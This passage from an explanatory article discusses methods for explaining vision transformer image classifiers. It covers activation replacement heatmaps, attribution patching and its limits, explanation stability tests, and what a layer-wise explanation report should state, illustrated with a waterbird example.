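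The two scores are not comparable, as the paper explains. The researchers altered the patch tokens just before the last block but kept the CLS token, which had already gathered information from the unaltered image. Removing concepts from the patches was therefore unlikely to change the prediction. The intact CLS token also makes the ViT's high insertion score of 0.98 less meaningful, because CLS could have produced the right class with few or no concepts restored. A fair test would need to remove each concept from CLS too, or make the change in an earlier block.

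Concepts can also be poorly localised on a CNN, so self-attention can't be the only reason for the problem. When the researchers applied the method to a ConvNeXt that classifies skin lesions, most concepts formed a ring around the lesion instead of covering its interior. The deletion score was 0.418, compared with 0.954 on a CNN for retinal photographs.

### Heatmaps from activation replacement

Activation replacement can also produce heatmaps, and *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way on ViTs. A basic version would replace one patch token at a time at a given block and score each of a ViT-B/16's 196 patches by how much the class logit changes.

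Such a map has a clearer meaning than rollout, but it costs far more. Covering 12 blocks would take 2,352 runs per picture. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that estimates the effect from a gradient:

estimated change in logit = (h_source − h_target) · ∂z/∂h

This approximation assumes that the logit z changes linearly with the activations h. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared its estimates with the effects of actually replacing activations in networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In one of them, the correlation was only 0.09. The largest positive effect predicted was for changes to direction words, but the actual effect was negative. Anyone using the approximation on a ViT should first check it against actual replacements on a sample of images.

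Real replacements can mislead too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several reasons, including an inserted activation that doesn't fit its new context and redundant circuits that do the same job. Redundancy especially affects heatmaps that change one patch at a time, because two water patches that can stand in for each other would both look irrelevant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest measuring interactions between parts as a warning sign. For a heatmap, one could replace a whole region at once and compare the effect with the sum of its patches' separate effects.

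### Should an explanation stay the same?

Whether an explanation should stay the same when someone alters a feature of the picture depends on how the network responds. If turning the water grey lowers the "waterbird" logit by 5 points, a relevance map that scores the water the same as before fails to reflect a real change. If recolouring a bus leaves the class scores and the later activations almost unchanged, a very different map would be a fault.

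A test of stability should therefore measure how both the map and the network change. For example, one could steer a "water" feature in small steps and check whether the relevance of the water patches changes with the feature's measured effect on the logit. A related check already in use, which Eshghi and colleagues call a sanity check, randomises the network's weights or labels. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

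Buratti and colleagues also report the rate at which the relevance assigned to a feature contradicts its effect on the output. With average fill on the same ViT, the rate was 0.11 for GradSkip and 0.23 for AttnLRP. This test also alters the picture, so it has the same problem of unnatural input. Eshghi and colleagues found that researchers often measure faithfulness, localisation and robustness with different protocols, so a method's good result on one of them is weak evidence of how it would compare on another.

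### What to report

A report of a layer-wise explanation should give the exact layer. "A middle layer" is too vague when the best starting layer was 7 in two DeiT models and 5 in another of the same depth. If the method combines several layers, the report should state the range and how the researchers chose it. Ideally, they should choose it using images that are not in the final test.

The report should also specify which tokens the method read or changed, because patch tokens at the water's location, all patch tokens, CLS and registers can each give different results at the same depth. It is just as important to specify the kind of change, since painting over a patch, dropping its token, setting its activations to zero and replacing them with activations from a matched picture are different experiments. A comparison with an equally large change elsewhere helps to show that the effect is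 specific.

Finally, the report should make clear whether the claim is about what a layer contains or about what the network uses. Some hypothetical findings for the bird picture show the difference:

| Finding | Justified claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads "water" from CLS after block 9 | CLS contains information that goes with water | The prediction depends on that information |
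| Rollout over blocks 7–12 highlights the water | Attention links the water's tokens to CLS | The water supports "waterbird" in particular |
| LRP gives the water patches 3 of 8 logit points | The chosen rules assign them that share | The logit would fall by 3 without the water |
| Replacing the water's tokens after block 6 lowers the logit by 3 | The prediction depends on those tokens at that depth | The tokens represent "water" and not just ripples or a blue colour |

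A finding of no effect should be reported in the same detail. If replacing the water tokens after block 10 leaves the logit unchanged, the prediction may have stopped depending on them at an earlier block. The result shows only that those tokens no longer affect the prediction after block 10.
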